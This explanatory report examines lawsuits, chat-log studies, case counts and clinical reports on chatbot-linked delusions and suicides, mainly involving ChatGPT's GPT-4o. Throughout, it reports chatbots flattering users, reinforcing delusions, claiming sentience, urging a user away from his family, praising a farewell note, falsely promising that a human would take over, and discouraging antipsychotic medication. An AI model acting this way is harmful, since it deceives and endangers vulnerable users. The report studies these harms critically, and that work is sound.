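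OpenAI asked the federal court to dismiss or pause Lyons's suit, arguing that the state case covered the same issues. Judge Richard Seeborg refused in April 2026. According to Daily Journal (2026), the state case centres on whether ChatGPT contributed to the killing of Adams, and the federal case on whether it contributed to Soelberg's suicide. Seeborg reasoned that a design could encourage one kind of harm without encouraging the other, and that OpenAI might have known of only one of the risks.

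The bank's suit has moved more slowly. In February, San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026) placed it in a coordinated proceeding, a California procedure that puts similar lawsuits from several counties before one judge. The order covered twelve cases, including those of Brooks and the Raines. OpenAI supported coordination, while the bank and Adam Raine's father opposed it. In August, the coordinating judge, Ethan Schulman, approved a team of lead lawyers for the plaintiffs, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026).

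### The chat logs of 19 users

In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) applied the same checklist to all 391,562 messages in the logs of 19 users. Moore had commented on Torres and Brooks for the newspaper.

Some of the 19 answered a survey for people who felt that a chatbot had harmed them psychologically, which the researchers had advertised online and by word of mouth. Others came through the Human Line Project, a support organisation for such people, and journalists referred a few more. The researchers excluded logs that were in other languages, that they could not parse or that showed no signs of delusion. They thank Brooks for helping to connect them with participants. Some of the logs had already featured in the press. The study is therefore a more systematic examination of the kind of case that newspapers had reported,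 but its sample isn't independent of their reporting.

The researchers read through the logs, drew up 28 codes for things that a user or chatbot might do in a message, and had a Gemini model apply them. Some of the results were:

| What the message does | How common |
| --- | --- |
| Chatbot ascribes grand significance to the user or the user's ideas | 37.5% of chatbot messages |
| Chatbot restates what the user said | 36.3% of chatbot messages |
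| Chatbot claims or implies that it is sentient | 21.2% of chatbot messages |
| Chatbot says that others admire the user | 3.6% of chatbot messages |
| User shows delusional thinking | 15.5% of user messages |

The paper gives two figures for the share of chatbot messages that contained at least one form of sycophancy, more than 70% and more than 80%. Sycophancy here includes restating what the user said, which a good listener also does, so the 37.5% for grand significance is a better measure of the flattery Brooks received. All 19 users at some point treated the chatbot as sentient, and all expressed friendship or romantic interest towards it. Conversations went on more than twice as long after a message expressing romantic interest as after other messages. Romantic messages may have prolonged the conversations, or users may have been more likely to express romantic interest when they were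 already set for a long conversation.

The percentages may be too high because the Gemini model seems to overcount. In 280 randomly drawn checks, it found the behaviour in question 49 times, while a majority of human raters found it 25 times. Percentages of all messages also depend heavily on two users, who supplied nearly half of them.

Two researchers checked every message that the model had flagged in the gravest categories. They confirmed 69 in which a user expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm. The chatbot discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56.4% of these cases, and encouraged or facilitated it in 9.9%. They also confirmed 82 messages with violent thoughts about others. The paper twice gives the share of cases in which the chatbot encouraged these thoughts as a third, and once as 17%. The lower figure is probably a mix-up with the 16.7% of cases in which the chatbot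 discouraged violence. If the higher figure is right, chatbots in these logs encouraged violence about twice as often as they discouraged it, which would make Soelberg's experience seem less unusual.

GPT-4o produced 81% of the messages for which the researchers could identify a model. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025 partly to reduce sycophancy, produced 11.8%. Moore and colleagues found sycophancy and delusions in the GPT-5 conversations as well, but had too little data to say whether the newer model was better.

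### What a transcript can settle

A complete transcript shows the order of events, which can rule out some explanations. In Brooks's transcript, ChatGPT praised his ideas while he was still doubtful, so it was not simply repeating a delusion he already had. Soelberg's posted videos can't show whether the same was true for him. In December 2024, five months before his chats became markedly more delusional, he told an old friend that he had a "connection to the divine". But he had been posting videos about chatbots since October, and what he and ChatGPT discussed off camera that autumn is unknown.

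Even a complete log leaves out much of the user's life. Louis encouraged Brooks by text message, and Torres's ketamine and Brooks's cannabis affected them whether or not the chats mentioned the drugs. A log also can't show what would have happened without the chatbot. Researchers can test whether another model would have replied differently, as Hill and Freedman did by giving the conversation to Claude and Gemini, but they can't run a similar test on Brooks. He might have explained pi to his son and gone back to recruiting, or, because he was stressed and sleeping badly, he might have become convinced of something else.

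These records also don't show how typical such conversations are, because there is still no count of heavy users who came to no harm. Torres, Brooks and most of the 19 users shared their logs because they believed something extraordinary or terrible had happened to them. Moore and colleagues excluded logs without signs of delusion, which makes sense in a study of delusional spirals, but those logs could show how often the same flattery does no harm.

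## What the lawsuits allege and how OpenAI answers

On 6 November 2025, the Social Media Victims Law Center and the Tech Justice Law Project filed seven lawsuits against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in California state courts. Relatives of people who died by suicide brought four of the suits, and survivors brought the other three on their own behalf. All seven concern GPT-4o. The ages and places of residence below come from the announcement by Tech Justice Law Project (2025).

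| Person | Age | Home | Alleged harm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zane Shamblin | 23 | Texas | Isolation from family, then suicide |
| Amaurie Lacey | 17 | Georgia | Suicide |
| Joshua Enneking | 26 | Florida | Suicide |
| Joe Ceccanti | 48 | Oregon | Delusions and involuntary commitment, then suicide |
| Jacob Irwin | 30 | Wisconsin | Mania and delusions, with over 60 days in hospital |
| Hannah Madden | 32 | North Carolina | Delusions and suicidal thoughts |
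| Allan Brooks | 48 | Ontario | Delusions |

Steakin (2025) reports in *Lawsuit alleges ChatGPT convinced user he could 'bend time,' leading to psychosis* that Irwin had no previous diagnosis of mental illness. Brooks's lawyers say that Brooks had none either.

### Zane Shamblin

Shamblin's parents tell his story largely through his chats. Their amended complaint, Lanier Law Firm's *Shamblin v. OpenAI* (2026), begins in October 2023, when he was a computer science student at Texas A&M University and asked ChatGPT coursework questions. When he asked that November how it was going, ChatGPT answered that it was just a computer program and had no feelings. In January 2024 he mentioned that he was putting off finding a therapist, and ChatGPT encouraged him to see one. By late 2024 it was writing to him in slang and drawing on saved memories of earlier chats.

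Shamblin became anxious and depressed around the end of 2024, and a doctor prescribed antidepressants that December. His parents blame ChatGPT, saying he was already spending unhealthy amounts of time on it and other AI products. But the messages they quote from those months are about Halloween cocktails and Christmas. The first replies that set him against his family come from a conversation that began on 31 May 2025, when he had just finished a master's degree and had not applied for any jobs. The quoted chats are therefore much better evidence about his last two months than about how his depression started.

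In that conversation he described panicking when his mother rang, and ChatGPT attributed the panic to a long pattern of judgement at home. His parents say nothing in his chat history suggested such a pattern. He stopped answering their calls on 4 June. When he felt guilty about ignoring his mother's birthday, ChatGPT told him that he didn't owe anyone his presence. His parents could see that his phone had not moved for days and asked police to check on him, which they did on 17 June. ChatGPT described the visit as "violating". When he later left a call from his father unanswered, ChatGPT called that a "power move". On 4 July, however, it offered to help him write a short message to his relatives.

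ChatGPT rarely offered Shamblin outside help. On 2 June he wrote that he had thought about suicide every day for about two months, and ChatGPT mentioned a crisis line twice in a conversation of nearly four hours. In early July it said that a trained human was taking over. When he asked whether it could really do that, it said that it couldn't and that the message appeared automatically. Brooks had received similar false assurances about reports to OpenAI, but Shamblin was suicidal when he received his.

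Shamblin's last conversation with ChatGPT began late on 24 July and lasted about four and a half hours. ChatGPT titled it "Casual Conversation". Shamblin said early on that he meant to die that night. According to the transcript, which his parents attached to the complaint, ChatGPT praised his farewell note and repeatedly asked whether he was ready. When he gave missing his younger brother's graduation as a reason to stay alive, it replied that this "ain't failure. it's just timing." By his parents' count, ChatGPT mentioned 988, the American crisis line, once, in roughly the last 15 minutes. In that time it also promised five times to bring in a human, though it had admitted three weeks earlier that it could not, and it ended the conversation with a farewell.

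The parents blame this on OpenAI's design choices, namely ChatGPT's default-on memory, its human and affectionate manner, and its flattery of him. They also blame changes to OpenAI's written rules. Until May 2024, the complaint says, these rules required ChatGPT to refuse any discussion of self-harm. Five days before releasing GPT-4o, OpenAI replaced them with its Model Spec, a published document on how its models should behave, which told ChatGPT to give users who raised the subject space to feel heard and never to "change or quit the conversation". In February 2025 the company moved suicide from its list of disallowed content to a section on situations that need extra care, while ChatGPT still automatically refused requests for copyrighted material.

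### Joe Ceccanti

Ceccanti used the same model as Shamblin, but their cases otherwise have little in common. According to Tech Justice Law's *Fox v. OpenAI, Inc., OpenAI Holdings, LLC, and Samuel Altman*, he was among the earliest users of ChatGPT and had no trouble with it until GPT-4o came out. He then came to believe that he had broken mathematics and physics. His exchanges with the chatbot turned to AI deities and eventually became symbols, gibberish and poetry.

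His wife, Kate Fox, who brought the suit, urged him to stop using it. When he tried, he had what the lawyers call withdrawal symptoms, and he had a break in which he didn't recognise her or himself. He was involuntarily committed and struggled to recover afterwards. During a later crisis, a behavioural health centre took him in but released him within hours. He then died by suicide.

Shamblin's lawyers can point to messages from the last minutes of his life. Fox's lawyers have to connect the death of her husband, Ceccanti, to delusions that had formed earlier, and OpenAI could argue that the real cause was the illness itself or his early release from care. The timing of his collapse could mean that he had become dependent on the chatbot, as the lawyers say, or that by then he had an illness that would continue without it. But Ceccanti's case fits the idea of a delusional spiral far better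 than Shamblin's does. Shamblin's parents describe a depressed man losing contact with his family, and no belief comparable to Ceccanti's.

### What the plaintiffs must prove

The main claim in all seven suits is strict product liability, which requires plaintiffs to show that a product was defective and that the defect caused harm, but not that the maker was careless. Under California law, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or if its risks outweigh its benefits. The plaintiffs also say that OpenAI was negligent and failed to warn users about psychological dependency. The four suits over suicides accuse the company of aiding suicide, and Shamblin's parents add manslaughter. These are still civil suits, and the plaintiffs use the criminal statutes as a standard of care that OpenAI allegedly violated. McGuireWoods' *When AI Allegedly Goes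 Wrong* (2025), a law firm's guide to the Shamblin case, calls such theories untested.

The negligence claim relies heavily on the release of GPT-4o. Shamblin's parents allege that Altman brought the launch forward to 13 May 2024, a day before Google planned to present a new Gemini model, and that OpenAI squeezed months of safety testing into a week. Citing a document that OpenAI published with GPT-5, they also argue that the company had tested GPT-4o mostly with single questions. GPT-4o scored 100% on refusing to give instructions for self-harm, but single-question tests would miss the effect of a long earlier conversation, which Hill and Freedman saw in Brooks's case.

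A jury weighing risks against benefits would probably want to know what a safer design looks like. The parents want ChatGPT to end conversations about suicide and direct the user to real help. With that design, the last conversation would not have happened as it did. The design would less clearly have been better on 2 June, when ending the conversation could have left Shamblin alone with his thoughts, and he might not have called the number. A chatbot that kept talking but pressed him to ring his father would also have been safer than the one he had.

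The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT's defects were a "substantial factor" in the deaths, the usual test in California. A defect must have contributed more than trivially, but it need not be the only cause. It normally doesn't count if the death would have happened anyway. For the claim about warnings, the plaintiffs also have to show that a warning would have changed what the user did. Shamblin's parents say their son, a computer science graduate, would have understood one. But Torres and Brooks kept talking to their chatbots for a while after they began to suspect them, and Shamblin kept talking to ChatGPT after it told him that its promise of human help was false.

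### Seven complaints from the same lawyers

The complaints resemble one another partly because the same lawyers wrote them. The Shamblin complaint calls his death "neither an accident nor a coincidence but rather the foreseeable consequence" of OpenAI's decisions, and Fortune (2025) quotes the same sentence from the Lacey complaint with only the name changed. Some of the reused text doesn't fit. Shamblin was 23, but one paragraph of his parents' complaint refers to "vulnerable minor users like Zane".

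In February 2026, San Francisco Superior Court granted the lawyers' petition to coordinate the cases. The petition attributes "AI-related delusional disorder" to everyone who died, including Adam Raine, whose parents do not allege a delusion and were no longer clients of the Tech Justice Law Project. It also lists a wrongful-death claim for Hannah Madden, who is alive.

Seven complaints give the same account of how ChatGPT does harm, but they are not seven independent observations of it. Lawyers routinely reuse text, and they have reason to prefer clients whose stories suit a claim they have already drafted. The reused text doesn't make the chats quoted in a complaint any less real. Dates and quoted messages are better evidence of whether the cases are alike than the general allegations, and the Shamblin and Ceccanti cases differ greatly in those details.

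### OpenAI's defences

In November 2025, OpenAI called the situations "incredibly heartbreaking" and said it was reviewing the filings, according to Fortune. The plaintiffs' lawyers said in their petition that they expected the company to raise the same defences in every case. The February order paused the cases until a coordinating judge took over, and barred further argument in the meantime over whether the complaints were legally sound.

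In its filings in the coordinated cases, OpenAI calls ChatGPT "a software-based service", as National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) reports. The wording matters because strict product liability applies to products. In the Setzer case, the judge treated the chatbot as a product because the mother's claims were about specific design features. Courts have split over the same question for social media. In 2023, a California court dismissed a negligent design claim against Facebook because Facebook was more like a service. In March 2026, a California jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in designing addictive features. SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product* describes that verdict as a significant precedent for thousands of similar suits.

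National Law Review raises another problem for the plaintiffs. Nobody programs a language model's individual replies, so it may be hard to trace a harmful sentence to a design decision or to name an alternative design that would have prevented it. This objection is stronger against claims about generated replies, such as the one about the brother's graduation, than against claims about decisions people at OpenAI made, such as writing the Model Spec and switching on memory by default. Someone presumably also wrote the automatic message about a human taking over, if ChatGPT described it correctly.

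In the Raine case OpenAI relied on Adam's earlier suicidal thoughts and on his breach of its terms of use. It could use the first argument against Shamblin's parents too, because their son had told them in 2023 that he once considered suicide in high school, and he was taking antidepressants months before ChatGPT's worst replies. American law doesn't generally excuse a defendant because the person harmed was unusually vulnerable, but a history of illness can be evidence that the harm would have happened anyway. This defence is weaker against Irwin and Brooks if they had no such history. Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm* describes a later plaintiff with bipolar disorder who acknowledges that he brought his delusions to ChatGPT but says that it drove him deeper into them.

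Shamblin's parents challenge OpenAI's terms of use in anticipation of the company relying on them. They say that the sign-up page hides the link to the terms in faint type above a large black button, and that the terms force users into arbitration and cap OpenAI's liability at the greater of $100 or what the user has paid. However, they describe the page as it looked in October 2025, and their son started using ChatGPT in October 2023. The argument that users break the rules by discussing suicide is also awkward for OpenAI if the company instructed ChatGPT to stay in such conversations.

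Courts have traditionally treated suicide as a person's own act, which can break the chain of causation between a defendant's wrong and the death. One exception is when the wrong left the person unable to resist the impulse. This is probably why Shamblin's parents allege that ChatGPT "overwhelmed" his free will. They also stress that he hesitated for hours, which is slightly at odds with a loss of free will but supports their claim that a different reply could have saved him.

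A woman is suing OpenAI in federal court over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, the company replied that it could not have known what he planned and had no duty to warn. Shamblin stated his intention plainly, so the equivalent dispute in his case would be whether OpenAI counts as knowing what only its software processed.

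### The litigation in 2026

The coordinated cases can still be tried separately and end differently. For the first eight suits alone, the plaintiffs' lawyers expected to question at least 20 OpenAI employees, 15 experts and 25 other witnesses. The judge approved their leadership team only in August 2026, so a verdict on what caused any of these deaths probably won't come soon. A case could also settle before a verdict, as the Setzer family's did.

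The proceeding has grown beyond the twelve cases in the February order. By mid-October the Tech Justice Law Project, now called Tech Justice Law, and its partners had filed a dozen complaints against OpenAI in California, many of them already in the proceeding. On 14 October they filed four more, for James Gates, Mathias Habib, Mariah Hill and Garrett Works. Bernard and Hendrix say they expect these four to join the proceeding.

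Habib was 15 and had no history of mental illness, according to Tech Justice Law (2026). His family alleges that ChatGPT raised philosophical subjects unprompted and persuaded him that living was suffering and that death would free him. Police found no family or emotional cause for his suicide, which weakens the defence of prior illness but doesn't show that ChatGPT was the cause. His father speaks of "a few conversations" over three months, far less than the sixteen hours a day that Shamblin reported spending on AI apps. Hill and Works survived what their lawyers call AI-induced psychosis. Hill had wanted to communicate with a dead loved one, and Works had wanted reliable information.

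Other plaintiffs were not users themselves. In April 2026 a woman sued OpenAI over her former boyfriend, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged his delusions and helped him produce false clinical-style reports about her. He sent them to her family, friends and clients, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT* (2026).

Other companies have been sued too. The suit over Suzanne Adams's killing also names Microsoft, and Fortune (2025) describes it as the first wrongful-death case about a chatbot to do so. By November 2025 the two organisations behind the seven suits also had six cases pending against Character.AI. In *Gavalas v. Google*, a father alleges that Gemini fed his adult son's delusions before the son's suicide. If the allegation is true, it is evidence that the problem is not limited to GPT-4o, even though Gemini had helped Brooks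 out of his own delusion.

Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and on 14 October the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued in their own state's courts. Bernard and Hendrix found large identical passages in the eight complaints, which share the same counsel. The main accusation is that OpenAI called its products safe, particularly to parents, when they were harmful. The examples include suicide, encouragement of delusions, bad tax advice and the collection of children's data. A state that sues over misleading claims generally doesn't have to prove what caused a particular death, so these cases could succeed without settling causation, the central question in the families' suits.

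## How many cases there are and whether chatbots caused them

Public counts of AI psychosis range from a dozen patients to more than half a million ChatGPT users a week, mainly because people are counting different things. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reported that The New York Times had found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalized and three died. The Human Line Project had collected almost 300 stories of delusional spirals by late 2025. *We Need to Know More About How AI is Affecting Mental Health* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026) put its total at almost 450, from 31 countries, by June 2026. Keith Sakata, a psychiatrist at the University of California, San Francisco, reported 12 cases among his own patients.

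| Count | Who counts | What qualifies | How cases arrive |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nearly 50 people | New York Times reporters | A mental health crisis during ChatGPT conversations | Reporters find them |
| Almost 450 stories | Human Line Project | A delusional spiral with any chatbot | People submit them |
| 12 patients | Keith Sakata | A hospital stay for psychosis that he links to chatbots | He treats them |
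| About 560,000 users a week | OpenAI | Possible signs of psychosis or mania in ChatGPT conversations | OpenAI analyses a sample |

The Times's count of three deaths omits some that were known at the time, presumably because it covers only cases the newspaper had uncovered itself. The same article mentions five wrongful-death suits against OpenAI. Chandra and colleagues, relying on press reports, report at least 14 deaths linked to delusional spirals.

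The Human Line Project's case count depends on publicity as well as on the number of crises. Pulitzer Center describes a man who had a breakdown while talking to the chatbot Grok and learned of the project months later from a news story. The project's founder, Etienne Brisson, accepts that the sample is biased because people choose to submit their stories. Most submissions involve ChatGPT, and more come from men than women. Brisson estimates that only about 5% of the conversations began with someone looking for therapy. Neither Brooks nor Torres was looking for therapy when his conversations began.

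These numbers can't be added together because some cases may be counted more than once. The Times describes Brooks, as an unnamed recruiter in Toronto, just before giving its tally, so he is presumably one of the nearly 50. He may well be among the Human Line Project's stories too, and he is one of the plaintiffs suing OpenAI. Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026) also retell his story without his name in a medical journal article, *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, but describe the video about pi as his son's assignment. A reader of all these accounts could easily take him for several men. Sakata's patients also reappear in the OECD's *AI Chatbots Linked to Wave of Psychosis and Mental Health Crises* (2025), an AI-generated entry in an incident monitor. The entry describes a "surge", which 12 patients of one psychiatrist can't establish.

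Some lists of chatbot-linked deaths are broader still and include killers who only asked a chatbot for information. An 18-year-old in Wales who killed his mother in October 2025 had asked the chatbot DeepSeek about weapons, after telling it that he was writing a book. A soldier who set off a bomb in Las Vegas in January 2025 had used ChatGPT to look up explosives. Such cases raise questions about what a chatbot should reveal, but the public accounts don't suggest that the conversations changed what either man believed. Counting them alongside Soelberg, whose delusions ChatGPT endorsed for months, makes the total harder to interpret.

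### What OpenAI's percentages measure

In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that in a given week 0.07% of ChatGPT's users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15% had conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. With 800 million weekly users, that is about 560,000 and 1.2 million people. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI's safety team analysed a statistical sample of conversations after the release of GPT-5 that August. The estimates may therefore be of little use for judging how common these problems were that spring, when Torres and Brooks were talking to GPT-4o.

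Au Yeung and colleagues point out that nobody outside the company has validated the figures. They still use the figures in their August 2026 paper, although ChatGPT had passed 900 million weekly users by June.

Shah and Morrin (2026), in *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, caution that OpenAI's reliance on automated analysis may affect the validity of its psychosis figure. Even a small error rate can distort a count of rare events. If the software wrongly flagged one user in 2,000, it would produce 400,000 false alarms a week, most of the 560,000. The software would also miss people who never mention their delusions to ChatGPT, so the true number could be higher or lower.

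Even a perfect count would measure distress in conversations, not harm caused by them. Someone who has had schizophrenia for 20 years and tells ChatGPT that the neighbours are plotting would count towards the 0.07%, whether the reply made the fear worse, eased it or changed nothing. News reports have blurred this distinction. One, reproduced in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms linked to AI, presents the estimate as around half a million users a week showing signs of "AI psychosis". The database also files the whole estimate as a single incident, *Incident 1253*, so anyone counting entries would count hundreds of thousands of people as one case.

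### How many suicides to expect anyway

The world suicide rate is about 9 per 100,000 people a year. At that rate, about 72,000 of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users would die by suicide each year, or nearly 200 a day, even if ChatGPT had no effect on anyone.

This calculation assumes that the same 800 million people use ChatGPT all year and that they resemble the world population in age, country and health. Neither assumption is quite right, because people start and stop using ChatGPT and its users may be more or less prone to suicide than average. But even at half the world rate, there would be 36,000 suicides a year among them.

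A person's use of ChatGPT before suicide is therefore almost no evidence that ChatGPT contributed. The evidence has to come from the conversations, such as the replies ChatGPT sent Zane Shamblin on his last night, which are troubling whatever the base rate.

The calculation doesn't rule out that ChatGPT increases suicides either. If it raised its users' suicide rate by 1%, there would be 720 more deaths a year, about 50 times the 14 that Chandra and colleagues cite, and the increase would be very hard to see in national statistics. A 1% decrease would save 720 lives a year, but nobody could identify the people saved. The short list of known deaths doesn't show which is closer to the truth, because a death is added only if someone finds the chats. The parents of one 29-year-old American woman discovered her months of conversations with ChatGPT five months after her death.

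At the world rate, about 1,400 users would die by suicide in a week. OpenAI's 0.15% amounts to 1.2 million users a week whose conversations suggest suicidal planning. Nearly all of them therefore survive the week, so the percentage is a poor guide to the number of deaths.

### Patients and their other risks

Clinicians can examine patients and ask about drugs, sleep and family history, which newspapers often can't do reliably. In *First Episode Mania with Delusions of Grandeur and Reference*, Østergaard (2026) reports a case in which the usual alternative explanations are weak. A man in his twenties began using ChatGPT intensely for his master's thesis and moved on to deeply personal matters. Over eight weeks he developed severe mania. He believed he belonged to an international resistance movement and could protect Europe from American tariffs by predicting the stock market, and ChatGPT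 consistently reinforced these beliefs. He had no history of drug use, and neither he nor his family had a history of mental illness. Seven months after leaving hospital he had no symptoms and a full-time job.

Østergaard concludes that the case supports the idea that chatbots can lead to severe delusions. It does, but mania often first appears in early adulthood, and a person who is becoming manic may well start writing to a chatbot for hours, so some of the intense use could have been an early symptom. Seven healthy months are also too few to rule out bipolar disorder, in which episodes can be years apart.

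Shah and Morrin's patient, a man in his thirties, had taken psilocybin, ketamine, cocaine and alcohol at a recreational event and then slept about five hours in six nights. He became convinced that his brain had been perfected. GPT-4o told him "You're not crazy" and suggested he might be "a prototype for what's next". It also gave some sensible advice, such as getting enough sleep and not leaving his job without a plan. Shah and Morrin think the drugs are the more likely cause and call any contribution from the chatbot speculative. The evidence that the chatbot interfered with his treatment is better. The transcript shows ChatGPT discouraging him from taking the antipsychotic olanzapine, and he cited a chatbot's advice when he refused the medication in the emergency department.

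Lost sleep is often the main rival explanation, but a chatbot can also do harm by keeping someone awake. *Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) describes a 13-year-old girl whose chatbot told her that a boy returned her feelings and suggested that she had supernatural powers. She arrived at hospital after a week of total insomnia, probably with a viral illness, and had been drinking highly caffeinated energy drinks. Her family had a history of mood disorders, and doctors later diagnosed her with bipolar disorder. All of this could explain her psychosis without the chatbot. But she also recalled staying up for five hours at night to talk to it, so it may have caused at least some of her lost sleep.

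The same difficulty arises with a 26-year-old American woman who came to believe that ChatGPT let her speak with her dead brother. The Wall Street Journal's *AI Chatbots Linked to Psychosis, Say Doctors* reports OpenAI's response that she took an antidepressant and a stimulant, described herself as prone to "magical thinking" and had gone long stretches without sleep. OpenAI is right to raise these points, but her lack of sleep would support its case only if ChatGPT wasn't what kept her awake.

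Østergaard and two Danish colleagues have also searched psychiatric patients' records. According to Olisaeloka and colleagues, they found 38 patients whose notes described harmful effects of chatbot use, most commonly delusions, suicidality and self-harm. These records depend less on press coverage than the newspaper cases do. However, the Danish researchers call the consequences "potentially harmful", and a clinician's note can't show how the patient would have fared without the chatbot. The search probably also missed patients whose clinicians never asked about chatbot use.

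Early reviews add less evidence than their number suggests, because they may describe people already covered in the news. *Psychosis in the Age of Large Language Models (LLMs)* (Tong, Gong and Yao, 2026) identifies four recurring delusional themes, but it takes its cases from an earlier compilation that relied on outlets such as The New York Times, Rolling Stone and Futurism.

### What tests of the models show about design

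Researchers can test how chatbots reply to someone who seems delusional, since trying to make people delusional would be unethical. For *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues ran 56 conversations of 20 turns each with GPT-4o and GPT-5. Another AI model played a user drawn to conspiracies, manic ideas or pseudoscience. In half of the conversations, research assistants pasted its messages into the ordinary ChatGPT window. The other half went through the API, the programmers' connection that most such tests use.

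In the ChatGPT interface, GPT-4o showed three times as much harmful behaviour as GPT-5, weighted by severity. Graders counted flattery, reinforcement of delusions, escalation and harmful advice. GPT-5 still flattered the user nearly once per reply. The two models suggested outside help about equally often, but GPT-4o did so mostly near the start of the conversation and GPT-5 mostly near the end, which is more useful if the user's condition is worsening.

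GPT-4o behaved nearly twice as badly through the API as in the ordinary chat window. In an August 2025 API test, GPT-5 showed about ten times as much bad behaviour as good. By October the ratio had roughly reversed, although the model's name had not changed. A published test may therefore be a poor guide to what a particular user saw. Kirgis and colleagues also had only 14 conversations for each combination of model and interface, without ChatGPT's memory, and their two human graders agreed only moderately.

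*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on conversations with 18 of the users whose chat logs Moore's group had already studied. The researchers gave each model a conversation up to one of the user's messages and had another AI model grade its new reply. GPT-5.4 showed delusional behaviour, such as endorsing a false belief, in 15.6% of replies, compared with 50.3% for GPT-4o. The rate in the original replies was 86.2%, but the researchers had picked those conversations because they were harmful, so GPT-4o's new replies are the fairer comparison.

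Newer models were not always better. GPT-4o did worse than the older GPT-4 Turbo, which scored 32.3%, while Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 64.1%. When the user had expressed suicidal thoughts, models failed to discourage self-harm 41.1% of the time with 350 earlier messages added, up from 30.0% without them. Most of the new replies came after only a short excerpt, so the results may understate what happens after weeks of conversation.

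Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that before the April 2025 update to GPT-4o, OpenAI tested several versions on users, who preferred one that made them more likely to return daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone warned that this version flattered users too readily, but OpenAI released it anyway. When the company withdrew it days later, it went back to a March version that Altman also called too sycophantic, which may be why delusional spirals continued.

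These findings make it hard to argue that sycophancy is unavoidable in chatbots, but they don't show how many people a better design would protect. The switch to GPT-5 in August 2025 could help estimate that number, because it changed the default model for hundreds of millions of people at once. If GPT-4o's behaviour was causing many psychotic episodes, there should have been fewer new ones afterwards, at least among users who didn't switch back. Counting submissions to the Human Line Project wouldn't test this, since people often come forward months later.

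### Cause, amplifier, theme or help

Østergaard's patient and Brooks's transcript are good evidence that a chatbot can cause psychosis in someone who was well. In the transcript, the chatbot's flattery came before Brooks's firm belief, though professionals disagree about whether he was psychotic. OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and followed 981 people for a month. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average, but people who are already lonely or unwell may use it more.

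Sakata takes the more cautious view that chatbots amplify delusions patients already have. He told The Wall Street Journal that the technology may not introduce the delusion, but it is "complicit in cycling that delusion". *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a clear example. A 19-year-old already believed that online media were sending him coded messages when he began spending his evenings with a chatbot he called Noah. The chatbot agreed with him that all chemicals were poisons and encouraged him to skip his antipsychotic medication. He improved over about three months, after his doctors switched him to long-acting injections and he cut back on the chatbot. Because both changes happened together, it is unclear how much each helped.

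Causing psychosis and amplifying it are hard to separate. Hill and Valentino-DeVries cite studies suggesting that 5 to 15% of people are prone to delusional thinking, which would be 40 to 120 million of ChatGPT's users. Most of them will never have a psychotic episode. If a chatbot triggers psychosis in one of them, it has amplified a vulnerability but also caused an episode that might never have happened. Olisaeloka and colleagues add that early symptoms can drive heavy chatbot use, which then makes the illness worse.

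The possibilities Tong and colleagues list include a more sceptical one, that the illness would have come anyway and the chatbot only supplied its theme. If this explained all the cases, delusions about AI would become more common as chatbots spread, but the total number of psychotic episodes would stay the same. Counting AI-themed cases can't test this, however many there are. The theme explanation also fits some cases badly. ChatGPT featured in the delusions of Shah and Morrin's patient, and it also discouraged him from taking olanzapine.

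Chatbots may also help people whom these counts leave out, since a teenager whom a chatbot persuaded to call a friend has no reason to contact a lawyer or the Human Line Project. In *The AI Chatbots That Tech Companies Are Aggressively Pushing to Billions*, Dupré (2026) reports on a review that found short-term reductions in loneliness alongside severe harms. Mills Rodrigo cites a panel of over 1,000 Americans aged 13 to 21 in which 13.1% had asked generative AI for mental health advice. Many young people with depression get no treatment, so some of them would have no one to turn to without a chatbot. In one test with simulated patients, however, chatbots did significantly worse than human therapists and responded appropriately to suicidal thoughts only 80% of the time.

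Estimating how much chatbots help and harm people would take conversation records and medical records for the same people, including those who stayed well. OpenAI has the conversations, and health services such as Denmark's have the diagnoses.
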